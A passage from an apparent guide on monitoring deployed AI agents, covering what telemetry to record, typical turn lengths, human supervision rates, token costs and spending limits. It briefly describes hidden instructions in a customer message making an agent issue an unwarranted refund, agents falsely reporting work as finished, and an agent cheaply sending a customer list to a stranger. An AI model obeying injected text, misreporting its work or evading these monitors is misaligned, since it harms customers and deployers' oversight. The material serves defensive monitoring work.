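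If one of the shop's sessions reads 5,000 customer records, the provider may see 5,000 ordinary calls and be unable to total them by session. Sampling by call also distorts the baseline for what agents usually do, because an agent that makes 200 calls per job counts 50 times as much as one that makes four.

The provider also can't see what happens outside the model. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place, or whether a person later reviewed an agent's work. A deployer can find out both from its own systems. But it can't see anyone else's agents, so it can't easily tell whether a sudden change is its own problem or affects everyone who uses the model.

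Anthropic has since added a partial way to link each of an agent's requests to the one before. Agents used to resend the whole conversation with every request. Anthropic's *Make long-running agents faster with message threads* (2026) introduces an option to send only what is new, along with the identifier of the previous response. But Anthropic holds the thread encrypted in memory, never writes it to disk and lets it expire five minutes after the last request, so an agent that waits ten minutes for a manager's approval will start a new thread. Anthropic presents the option as a way to reduce delays and doesn't mention using it to study agents.

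Providers can also share some of their usage data with deployers. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for 29 October 2026 announce usage and cost reports that a customer can group by model, API key, and the user or service account behind each request. If the shop gave each agent its own key, it could see each agent's costs without building anything.

### Recording the words or only the actions

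The deployer also has to decide how much to record about each action. Metadata covers which tool the agent called, when, for how long, at what cost and with what result. Content is the text of the prompts, the model's outputs, the inputs and results of tools, and sometimes the model's reasoning. OpenTelemetry's conventions make recording content optional, and Holloran notes that the default setting captures none.

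Metadata is enough for many alarms. The shop could use it to catch 300 refunds in an hour, a session that reads 5,000 records, or a turn that skips the rules check. But metadata alone would not reveal an agent that makes the usual calls for a bad reason. Suppose hidden instructions in a customer's message cause the agent to refund a kettle that arrived intact. The agent makes the same five tool calls as for the cracked kettle, and only the text is different. AAIF lists other failures that raise no error, such as an agent that misreads a tool's result or reports a job as finished after skipping a check.

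Recorded reasoning can help explain why an agent chose a tool, but it is weaker evidence than the agent's actions. Wang notes that the OpenTelemetry conventions don't expose a model's private reasoning. AAIF advises teams to write summaries from the trace rather than from the agent's own account, which may not match what the agent did.

Recording the content of conversations puts customers' privacy at risk. Customers type in addresses, medical details and card numbers, and the log keeps a second copy. Holloran warns that a company's tracing vendor probably has looser access controls than the company's own database. An analyst who isn't allowed to open the customer table, or a thief who breaks into the log store, might therefore be able to read the same details in a trace. AAIF recommends removing sensitive data before it leaves the company's trusted systems, which reduces the exposure but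 may also remove details an investigator needs.

Storage costs depend heavily on how the deployer records the text. At about four characters per token, the shop's 20,000 sessions of 15,000 tokens take up just over a gigabyte a month, which is trivial. A coding agent might make 300 requests in a single session, with an average of 150,000 tokens of conversation in each. Saving every request in full would take about 180 megabytes, while saving each message once would take about 1.2 megabytes if the conversation ends at 300,000 tokens. Metadata can cost money too, because some services charge by the span. InfoQ reports that Cloudflare counts every span as a billable event, including internal ones that its agent display doesn't show.

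Google Cloud's anomaly detector can examine an agent only if the customer records prompts and responses, so a deployer that records only metadata can't use it. The detector also works only with logs in Google's US storage regions, which rules it out for a company that must keep its customers' messages in Europe. Microsoft makes collecting prompt snippets optional. Scalzi recommends turning it on, but sounds a little doubtful about Microsoft's assurance that the product removes sensitive information.

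An operator may hold content that its staff are not allowed to read. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers could not manually inspect the data behind their study, so Claude classified the tool calls and the team worked with groups of similar calls. This protects customers, but the researchers could check the classifications only against internal data. Their system also dropped any group with too few calls or customers. That is sensible for a study of typical use, but it could remove behaviour unique to one customer's agent, which is often what a security team is looking for.

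For most deployers, the best start is probably to record metadata and a few facts taken from the content. A shop, for example, can record the refund amount and order number as separate fields without keeping the customer's message. AAIF suggests a "context receipt" for each run, which lists the documents the agent retrieved, their versions and the number of tokens they added, but leaves out their text. AAIF would capture full content only for failures, a sample of runs or deliberate debugging.

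If the shop samples the text of one session in a hundred, it will probably have no text for the session that triggers an alarm. It could instead keep all the text for a week and then delete the text of any session that no alarm has flagged. The analyst would usually have the text needed to investigate an alarm, but the shop would always be holding a week of its customers' messages.

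## How long do agents run, and how closely do people supervise them?

A deployer with good records can measure how long its agents run, but few deployers publish their measurements. Most public figures therefore come from companies that make coding agents and can follow whole sessions. These figures are fairly consistent for typical runs, in which a coding agent works for about a minute and then stops, but they differ much more for the longest runs. Hardly anyone has published running times for agents that do other kinds of work.

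### A typical turn lasts about a minute

For its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic timed each turn from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. Over the previous few months, the median had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds.

Other coding agents have turns of similar length. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a median turn of 63 seconds for GitHub Copilot's coding agent, based on 13.5 million sampled sessions from 3.2 million users in the United States during the first week of June 2026. *Agent Metrics*, published by the code editor company Zed, lists ten agents with medians between 37 and 80 seconds. Copilot's median in Zed is 41 seconds, about a third shorter than in the Microsoft editors that Liu and colleagues studied, so what is normal for a product can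 depend on the editor it runs in.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports a median turn of one minute in Claude Code records from customers of Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams' work. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Jellyfish counts in whole minutes and adds one minute to every turn. A five-second turn that starts and ends within the same minute therefore counts as one minute.

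### The longest turns

Turn length is heavy-tailed, meaning that most turns are short but a few are very long, so the average is a poor guide to the extremes. In the Copilot data, turns averaged 396 seconds, slightly more than the 90th percentile of 392 seconds. About nine in ten turns were therefore shorter than the average, and a deployer that reported only the average would overstate the length of a typical turn.

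Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, so newcomers may have changed the mix, and that people may have gone back from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

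At Jellyfish's customers, 5% of turns lasted more than 8 minutes, 1% more than 27 minutes and 0.1% more than 94 minutes. The last figure is about twice Anthropic's, but that doesn't mean agents run twice as long at companies. Jellyfish's figures on the longest turns run to late April 2026, and they include time when the agent was idle. Jellyfish also did not separate sessions started by a person from those started by a script, and scripted sessions might well run longer.

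It is unclear why the longest turns grew. Anthropic argues that better models can't be the whole explanation, because the increase was smooth while new models are released at intervals. It thinks users also came to trust the agent more and gave it more ambitious tasks. Jellyfish found a more abrupt increase. The 99.9th percentile held at roughly 70 to 100 minutes with the model Opus 4.6, then rose above 150 minutes during early adoption of its successor, Opus 4.7, before settling near 90. But the heaviest users are probably the first to try a new model, which could produce the same spike even if the model took no longer over any given task. Separating these explanations would require comparing the same people doing the same kind of work before and after a release.

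An agent does not always do much work in a long turn, either. Jellyfish found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish, and another that woke every ten minutes to check something and produced nothing. Liu and colleagues describe long turns in which a command or a build fails and the agent keeps retrying. About 9% of Copilot turns were like this, with a median of 36 model calls. So an alarm about a long turn could mean that the agent is doing a big job, waiting for something, or dealing with a fault.

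Running time also depends on the model's speed. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Opus 4.6 that generates text 2.5 times as quickly. A 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating text would take 18 minutes in fast mode, and the agent's scope would appear to have shrunk even though it did the same work. A deployer can avoid this mistake by recording the number of tool calls as well as the time.

### Why turns, sessions and steps don't match

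Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent works for one minute and makes five tool calls. The programmer spends eight minutes reading the result and asks for a change, and the agent works for another minute and makes three more tool calls. Each turn lasted one minute, but the session lasted ten. It had eight tool calls, or 18 steps if the company counts model calls as well as tool calls, as Liu and colleagues do. These numbers are all correct, but they are of little use for checking one another.

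Session length mostly measures how long the agent waits for people. If a programmer leaves a session open during an hour-long lunch, the session gets an hour longer, but the agent does no extra work. In the Copilot data, waiting for the user took up about 80% of a typical session with more than one turn. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) reports a similar share from Anthropic's study of its own staff.

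Another measure is the total length of all the turns a person starts in a day. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) calculated this for Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had 2.5 hours of turns, though the total doesn't show whether these were many short turns or one long one. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, which is possible because they run several agents at once.

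| Study | What it timed | Median | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code turns | 45 seconds | Over 45 minutes at its peak (99.9th percentile) |
| Jellyfish Research | Claude Code turns at companies, with idle gaps | 1 minute | 94 minutes (99.9th percentile) |
| Liu and colleagues | Copilot turns | 63 seconds | 6.5 minutes (90th percentile) |
| Liu and colleagues | Copilot sessions, with waiting for the user | 4.2 minutes | 3 hours (90th percentile) |
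| Johnston and colleagues | One OpenAI employee's Codex turns in a day | 2.5 hours | 71 hours (99th percentile) |

Even the rows about turns may not be exactly comparable. Liu and colleagues' summary gives a median of 4.5 model calls per turn, but a single turn can only have a whole number of calls. They may have averaged the calls per turn within each session before taking the median, which would give a session with one turn as much weight as a session with 50.

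Some studies instead measure how long a task would take a person. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual users had given Codex at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. A model estimated those hours, and OpenAI calls them directional rather than exact. They also don't show how long the agent ran. METR, which tests what AI models can do, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic distinguishes that estimate from its own figure of about 42 minutes for the longest turn in a thousand, which is elapsed time, so the two don't conflict.

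### How people supervise coding agents

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can choose to have every action approved automatically. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of their sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes both differences to people switching from checking every step in advance to watching for trouble.

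This is plausible, but other explanations also fit the data. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The comparison of approvals covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published had averaged about five a day. These unusually heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

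The agent can also stop to ask a question, and on complex tasks it did this more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and it asked for approval or confirmation in only 11%. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A deployer may want to count these separately, since they are the most likely to reveal a fault. Not every deployer can, because Jellyfish could not tell from its records whether a user was stopping the agent or just adding information.

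How much an agent does between instructions also depends on the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each instruction led to about ten actions on average and sometimes over 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The agent took about 16 actions per turn when it made most of the planning decisions, compared with about eight when the user kept control of the details.

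An instruction from a novice typically led to about five actions, and one from an expert to about 12. But much of this gap seems to come from differences in the work. After the researchers adjusted for the kind of task, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up their five-level scale of expertise added only 9%. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that makes about 41% more actions, compared with about 140% more in the raw figures. Claude rated the users' expertise from the session transcripts, based partly on how precisely they gave directions, so the rating may reflect good instructions as much as knowledge of the subject. Even so, an agent's tool calls per turn will probably rise if a more expert colleague takes it over.

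Much supervision doesn't show up as approvals or interruptions. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers restricted agents before starting them, planned the work with them, watched them run and reviewed the results afterwards. In the trace, someone who lets an agent run alone all morning and then reads every line of its code will look less careful than someone who clicks "approve" 50 times without reading.

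Reading everything that agents write may not be realistic. Fortin reports from Anthropic's staff study that even non-technical employees would need more than half their working week to read all of their agents' output. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

Jellyfish tried to measure supervision directly, as the share of a turn's time in which a person was actively involved. That share was 30% or less in 83% of the longest turns, but in only 9% of turns below the 90th percentile of length. Some of this difference could simply reflect the length of the turns. One minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 94-minute one, so long turns will tend to look unsupervised even if people spend as much time on them as on short ones.

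### What a million tool calls can reveal

In Anthropic's February sample of 998,481 API tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. About 8,000 calls (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

When the researchers checked some of Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement but sometimes found it where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But the estimates leave out any review by a customer's staff after the fact. Some calls also came from tests rather than real work. So 73% reasonably describes how the calls looked, but it isn't a suitable target for deployers or a reliable estimate of how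 much supervision agents get.

Complex work seemed to get less supervision. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and in 67% of calls on the most complex. Anthropic notes that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Deployers therefore need a baseline most for long, complicated jobs, because people are less likely to be watching them.

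Survey results on company policy are less settled. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that 56% of respondents in August let agents make some changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. Few companies are likely to reverse such a policy within a month, so a different group of respondents may explain much of the drop. The question also combines current practice with plans, so it is less useful for measuring current supervision.

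### Agents outside coding

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the API tool calls, and no other field for more than a few per cent. Office work is better represented in Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026), which classifies 1.2 million sessions of the company's agent for general work in May 2026. Only 8.7% were software development, while a third were business processes such as combining updates into a report. Customer support made up 0.8%. But the study doesn't report running times, step counts or approval rates, so a shop with a refund agent can't use it to find out how long a customer support session normally lasts.

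*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about supervision in other industries. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and 306 survey responses from people who build agents, and focuses on the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. These came from 26 fields, most commonly technology, finance and corporate services. In 68% of the systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% it takes fewer than five.

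Those percentages come from only 60 answers, because every question was optional. Even with a random sample of that size, the 68% could be off by about 12 percentage points. This sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited through a Berkeley conference, an online course, an industry meetup and their own professional networks. The builders also counted the steps themselves. If they counted as Liu and colleagues do, ten steps would contain only four or five tool calls, but if they counted whole stages of a business process, ten steps could contain hundreds of tool calls.

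The interviews help explain why the limits are so low. Sixteen of the 20 teams had set out the sequence of tasks in advance. One healthcare team's insurance-approval agent always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and then identifies risks, and it chooses its own actions only within each stage. Teams said they restricted agents on purpose, to keep them reliable. This makes a baseline easier to build, because an agent with a fixed sequence of stages has a much narrower range of normal behaviour than a coding agent. An ordinary rule could also easily catch a step count above the limit.

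Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, so many of these limits may have changed. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) uses more recent data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Sunday's share of businesses' weekly token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of company card transactions. If agents were working around the clock, that share would move towards one seventh, or 14.3%. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

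The timing is better evidence that employees start the work than that they supervise it. An employee can launch ten agents on a weekday and check none of them. The number of unattended agents could also be rising quickly, with ordinary office use rising faster. Unattended agents are hard to find in the other studies too. Anthropic's expertise study leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity, and Johnston and colleagues leave out turns that run as part of a script. As a result, unattended agents have the fewest published figures, although they most need a baseline because nobody is there to notice a problem.

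### What the shape of scope means for a baseline

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the median length of a Claude Code turn barely changed, while the longest turns nearly doubled in length. A company that tracked only the median would have missed this. An alarm set at 25 minutes in September, when about one turn in a thousand lasted that long, would have gone off more and more often through the autumn without anything going wrong. Deployers therefore need to track several percentiles and expect the highest ones to move first, though this doesn't always happen. At OpenAI, Johnston and colleagues found that daily running time grew by nearly 88% at the 99th percentile in about two months, but grew proportionally faster at lower percentiles.

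High percentiles are also hard to measure with few turns. A company with 40,000 turns a month has 40 above the 99.9th percentile, but one with 2,000 has only two, so a single agent stuck waiting for a test could greatly change the figure. A small deployer would do better to track the 95th or 99th percentile and look at the few longest turns individually.

The overall figures can shift because the mix of users changed, even if the agents did not. Suppose half of a company's sessions come from experienced users, who auto-approve 40% of the time, and half from new users, who do so 20% of the time. The overall rate is 30%. If the company gives agents to many more employees and new users make up three quarters of sessions, the rate falls to 25%, although nobody has become more careful. Changes in the mix can be very large. OpenAI reports that the number of non-developers using Codex at organizations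 grew 189-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026.

Separate baselines for different kinds of user reduce this problem. Liu and colleagues divide Copilot's users into five groups. The largest group, at 42%, mostly has the agent read and search files, with a median of about five tool calls per turn. Another 9% give it long jobs, with a median of 20 calls, and 8% only chat, with none. A single limit of 15 calls would regularly flag the users who give the agent long jobs. It would also miss a chat user whose agent suddenly started running commands, which is much stranger. The day of the week also matters, because Copilot sessions are fewer but longer at weekends.

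Published figures go out of date quickly. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%. A company that judged its own agents in April against the October figures would have flagged many normal sessions as anomalies. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues at the University of Washington have released records of roughly 4,300 of their own coding sessions, which other teams can study. But these sessions average about 100 tool calls each, more than twice the Copilot average of 44, so they are a poor guide to how an ordinary programmer's agent behaves, and they too will go out of date.

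The way a company labels its data can change too. Anthropic's Cowork researchers noticed that the shares of different kinds of work shifted around 11 May 2026. The shift looked more like a change in their labelling system than in what people were doing, so they used only data from after it. A deployer that uses a model to classify its agents' sessions should record which version it used, and reclassify some old sessions whenever the version changes.

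## What does an agent normally cost to run?

For each task, an organization pays for the model's tokens, any tools that charge for use, the computers that run the agent, and the time people spend reviewing its work. Suppose the 6 cents the shop pays for a typical session covers only the tokens. The courier charges 1 cent to look up a delivery, and the server that runs the agent adds a fraction of a cent. A manager who earns $30 an hour spends two minutes checking one session in twenty, which comes to 5 cents per session. Review costs the shop nearly as much as the model does, but it isn't on the provider's invoice.

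People's time probably matters even more in software engineering. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) compares the token use of 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains with their commits (saved changes to code). It describes the engineers' own time as the larger cost, but has no data on it. By contrast, Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, says his own team's computing costs are "far beyond the costs of the employees" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*). His team does deep learning research, though, so its computing bill probably includes much more than agents.

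### Why long tasks cost more than their length suggests

An agent normally resends the whole conversation with each call, so its input grows at every step. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and each step adds 2,000. The input is 10,000 tokens on the first call, 12,000 on the second and 28,000 on the tenth, for a total of 190,000. If the task takes 40 steps, the last call has 88,000 input tokens and the total is 1.96 million, which is about ten times as much input for four times as many steps.

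For *n* steps, a starting context of *c* tokens and growth of *g* tokens per step, the total is *nc* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. The second term grows roughly with the square of *n* and makes up most of the total in a long task. This is a large part of why agents use so many more tokens than chatbots. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that coding tasks took an agent about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical conversation about code.

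Caching makes the rereading cheaper. In July 2026, Anthropic's list prices for Claude Opus 5 were $5 per million input tokens, 50 cents per million read from the cache and $25 per million output tokens, according to Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. At those prices, the input for the two tasks would cost:

| | 10 steps | 40 steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
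| Without caching | $0.95 | $9.80 | 10.3 |
| With caching | $0.22 | $1.38 | 6.2 |

The second row assumes the cache holds everything the model has already read, and excludes any charge for storing it. Caching cuts the cost of the longer run by 86%, but the cost still grows faster than the number of steps.

The saving from caching disappears if the agent waits too long. Anthropic keeps cached text for five minutes by default for customers who pay by the token. If the agent waits ten minutes for a manager's approval before step 40, Anthropic has to process all 88,000 tokens again, and the input for that step costs 44 cents instead of about 5. Someone reading the cost records could mistake the effect of the manager's delay for waste by the agent.

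A deployer can also trim the context. If the agent summarizes it back down to 10,000 tokens after every ten steps, the 40-step task needs about 850,000 input tokens, including those it reads to write the three summaries. That is less than half the original total, but the cost falls by a smaller proportion because most of the tokens avoided are cheap cached ones. Trimming can even raise the cost. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results increased the cost by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

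Whether trimming is worthwhile depends on which tokens cost the most, and this varies. In Bai and colleagues' analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, rereading cached tokens was the largest cost at every stage of a task. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) found that with the model Kimi K3, output made up 2.7% of tokens but 51% of the cost. A deployer in Smékal's position would save more by getting the agent to take fewer turns than by trimming.

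Using several agents multiplies these costs. Anthropic estimates that a team of Claude Code agents uses about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when each agent plans its work before starting, because each keeps its own context.

### What companies spent in 2026

Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* gives average costs for companies that use Claude Code. In 2026, the average was about $13 per developer per active day and $150 to $250 per developer per month, and 90% of users stayed below $30 per active day. A mid-2025 version of the page gave $6 a day and about $50 to $60 a month.

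OpenAI's researchers use far more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) valued the median researcher's use in mid-August at over $600 a day at list prices, and the 90th percentile at over $7,000. The November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reported that the median was $2,400 a day by October.

| Population | Measure | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Companies using Claude Code, mid-2025 | Average per developer per day | $6 |
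| Companies using Claude Code, 2026 | Average per developer per active day | $13 |
| OpenAI's research organization, mid-August 2026 | Median per researcher per day | Over $600 |
| OpenAI's research organization, October 2026 | Median per researcher per day | $2,400 |

The last figure is about 185 times Anthropic's average for 2026, but the two measure different things. Anthropic counts spending on one product by developers at many companies. OpenAI counts most of the coding agents its researchers use, and its "researchers" include people who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI also makes the models, so its researchers' use probably costs it less than the list price. In mid-August, the research organization's agents together worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked.

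These groups need separate baselines. An alarm set at $30 a day would go off every day for most of OpenAI's researchers, while one set high enough to avoid that would let an ordinary developer's agent waste thousands of dollars unnoticed.

Even OpenAI's own baseline went out of date quickly. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median researcher's daily use rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and about $600 in late August. If OpenAI had set an alarm in June at $450 a day, three times the median, more than half of its researchers would have triggered it by the end of August. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson estimates the recent growth rate, and the October figure fits that estimate well.

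Even within one company, the average is a poor guide to how much an individual uses. At JetBrains, the engineer at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens over five weeks as the one at the 10th. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, the gap ranged from 39-fold to 240-fold. But the same engineers tended to use the most tokens throughout. Role and team barely predicted token use, so an engineer's own history would be a much better baseline for cost than a peer group based on job title.

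Growth like this has surprised companies. Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, according to Agarwal and colleagues. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Uber then capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month. An overrun can come from a poor forecast as well as from waste. A company that budgeted for 2026 at Anthropic's mid-2025 average of $50 to $60 a month per developer would also have run out in under four months if each developer had cost $200. Landymore repeats a report that another company spent $500 million on Claude in one month, but this is weaker evidence because the company is unnamed.

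### The same task can cost twice as much the second time

Bai and colleagues gave eight models 500 coding tasks and ran each task four times. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another.

Smékal used only five tasks but repeated each one 15 times under every combination of prompt and settings, for 2,700 runs. Within a combination, costs typically varied by a factor of 1.34 (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). If the logarithms of the costs follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the runs of a $1 task will cost between 75 cents and $1.34. The most expensive of four runs would then typically cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, which is close to Bai and colleagues' result.

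The variation seems to extend beyond these two experiments. *TokenCast* (2026) repeated 48 tasks from four benchmarks eight or 16 times each and reports wide differences between runs. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) repeated its tasks ten times and warns that a difference of around 10% on a single task may be noise.

A security team can infer very little from one run that costs somewhat more than usual. With Smékal's spread, about one run in a hundred of a $1 task would cost more than $2 by chance, so a company that runs the task 1,000 times a day and flags every run above $2 would get about nine false alarms daily. Averages are much more informative. The average of 100 runs would usually stay within about 3% of its normal value, so a 10% rise would be unlikely to happen by chance.

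That calculation assumes that the tasks and settings stay the same, but both change in daily use. In Smékal's experiment, replacing a detailed request with a short description of what the user wanted increased the cost by 30%. Raising the model's thinking effort from lowest to highest increased it nearly fivefold. A user who writes shorter requests, or an administrator who changes a default, could trigger an alarm even though the agent did nothing wrong.

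Some serious problems also cost almost nothing, so a low bill is not evidence that a session was safe. The shop's agent could send its customer list to a stranger with a few tool calls, which would cost less than handling a normal refund.

### Caps, budgets and learned thresholds

A deployer can limit spending in three main ways. A fixed cap stops an agent when its total spending reaches a set amount. A per-task budget gives each job its own limit, based on what that job should cost. A learned threshold is based on past runs and usually alerts someone without stopping the agent.

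Suppose a company's coding agent typically spends $1 on a bug. The company sets a cap of $100 a day and a threshold of $6 per run, which 99% of past runs stayed below. A budget for each task is harder to set, because neither people nor models predict costs well. In Bai and colleagues' study, 6.7% of the tasks that experts expected to take a person under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task they expected to take over an hour. The models consistently underestimated their own token use, and their predictions correlated only weakly or moderately with actual use (0.39 at best).

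A trial run improves cost predictions. Smékal ran a new task once, for 11 cents, and used the result to predict its average cost with other prompts and settings. The typical error was 36%, compared with 161% without the trial. Multiplying the prediction by 1.9 gave a budget that covered the average cost in 90% of cases.

| Case | Cap of $100 a day | Budget of $1.90 | Threshold of $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
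| Runaway loop | Stops it at $100 | Stops it at $1.90 | Alerts someone at $6 |
| Hard bug that needs $8 | Lets it finish | Stops it early | Alerts someone, lets it finish |
| 80% price cut | Allows five times the tokens | Allows five times the tokens | Misses excess use until the company updates it |

If a failing build sends the agent into a runaway loop of retries that costs $1 a minute, the budget stops it after two minutes and the cap after 100. The threshold triggers an alert after six minutes, which helps only if someone can respond. Plumb (2026) reports in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* that 21% of enterprises can't stop such spending in real time. The data can also arrive too late. Anthropic updates the spending report for its Team and Enterprise plans once a day, so a company that relied on the report alone might not learn of the loop until the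 next morning.

A slow loop can escape all three. Anthropic warns that a scheduled task in Claude Code sends the full context every time it runs, even if the session is otherwise idle. With an 88,000-token context, an hourly task and an expired cache, each run would cost 44 cents at Opus 5 prices. The monthly total would be more than $300, even though each run stays well below $1.90 and each day's total well below $100. The company would need to track each agent's monthly total to notice.

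The budget does the most harm on the hard bug because it stops the agent with the job unfinished. If someone then has to start again, the company has wasted $1.90. The threshold is better here because a person can look at the run before deciding whether to stop it. They can't tell from the cost alone whether the agent is stuck, but they might be able to tell from the trace. Bai and colleagues found that expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files. They also found that success rates stopped improving beyond a middling cost, so an agent that has spent several times the usual amount may not be getting closer to an answer. A budget could also change as the agent works. *TokenCast* forecasts a run's total use while it is in progress and gives a range instead of a single number, so the company could see in advance that the agent is likely to reach its limit.

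Price changes affect all three limits if the company sets them in dollars. Woolf records that OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July 2026. A task that had cost $1 on that model then cost 20 cents, so an agent could use five times its normal tokens and still cost only $1. A company can correct its limits the same day by applying the new prices to last month's token records. Tracking tokens as well as dollars would also help.

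A new model is harder to adjust for because it may use a different number of tokens for the same work. On Bai and colleagues' tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5. The company can't predict such a difference from old records, so it would have to run some familiar tasks on the new model several times. It may not have long to do this. At JetBrains, a newly released model accounted for 45% of all spending within two weeks.

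Most companies would probably do best with a generous spending cap to limit the worst loss, a threshold that triggers a review, and per-task budgets only for routine jobs. A budget works better if the agent can pause and ask for more money than if it has to abandon the job.

### Cost per completed task

Total spending rises whenever an agent gets more work, so on its own it is a poor sign of trouble. Suppose the shop's agent handles 20,000 sessions in a month for $1,200 and resolves 18,000 complaints, at 6.7 cents each. If sessions, spending and resolved complaints all rise by half the next month, the cost per complaint is unchanged and nothing is wrong. If the agent instead resolves only 15,000 complaints, the cost of each rises to 8 cents even though total spending is still $1,200.

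The cost of a completed task includes the cost of failed attempts. An agent that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $2 per completed task, while one that costs $1.50 and succeeds 90% of the time costs $1.67. Failed attempts can also be unusually expensive. The models in Bai and colleagues' study generally used more tokens on tasks that none of them solved than on tasks that all of them solved, perhaps because they couldn't detect when to stop.

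The shop can count resolved complaints, but much other work has no obvious unit. Some companies divide token costs by merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a team has accepted. Agarwal and colleagues cite Jellyfish data in which the heaviest users merged nearly three times as many pull requests as the lightest, at about 300 times the cost per pull request. Waste might explain the higher cost, but the JetBrains results suggest it could also come from work other than writing code. In 89% of their evaluations of a coding agent, technical staff had used it that week for something besides writing code, such as analysis, research or planning. Up to about two fifths of the engineers' token use didn't vary with their commits. Cost per commit was also unstable, and the engineers with the highest figures changed over the five weeks.

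A deployer therefore needs to define "completed" separately for each kind of task, and to check quality as well as quantity. If the shop's agent refunded everyone immediately, it would resolve more complaints with fewer tool calls. Its cost per complaint would fall, but the shop would lose far more on refunds than it saved on tokens.

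## Which systems and data do agents normally use?

An agent's access can mean what the deployer has granted, what the agent uses or what the task needs, and these often differ widely. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store and share code. If the user logs in with an older type of access token, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can open. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository.

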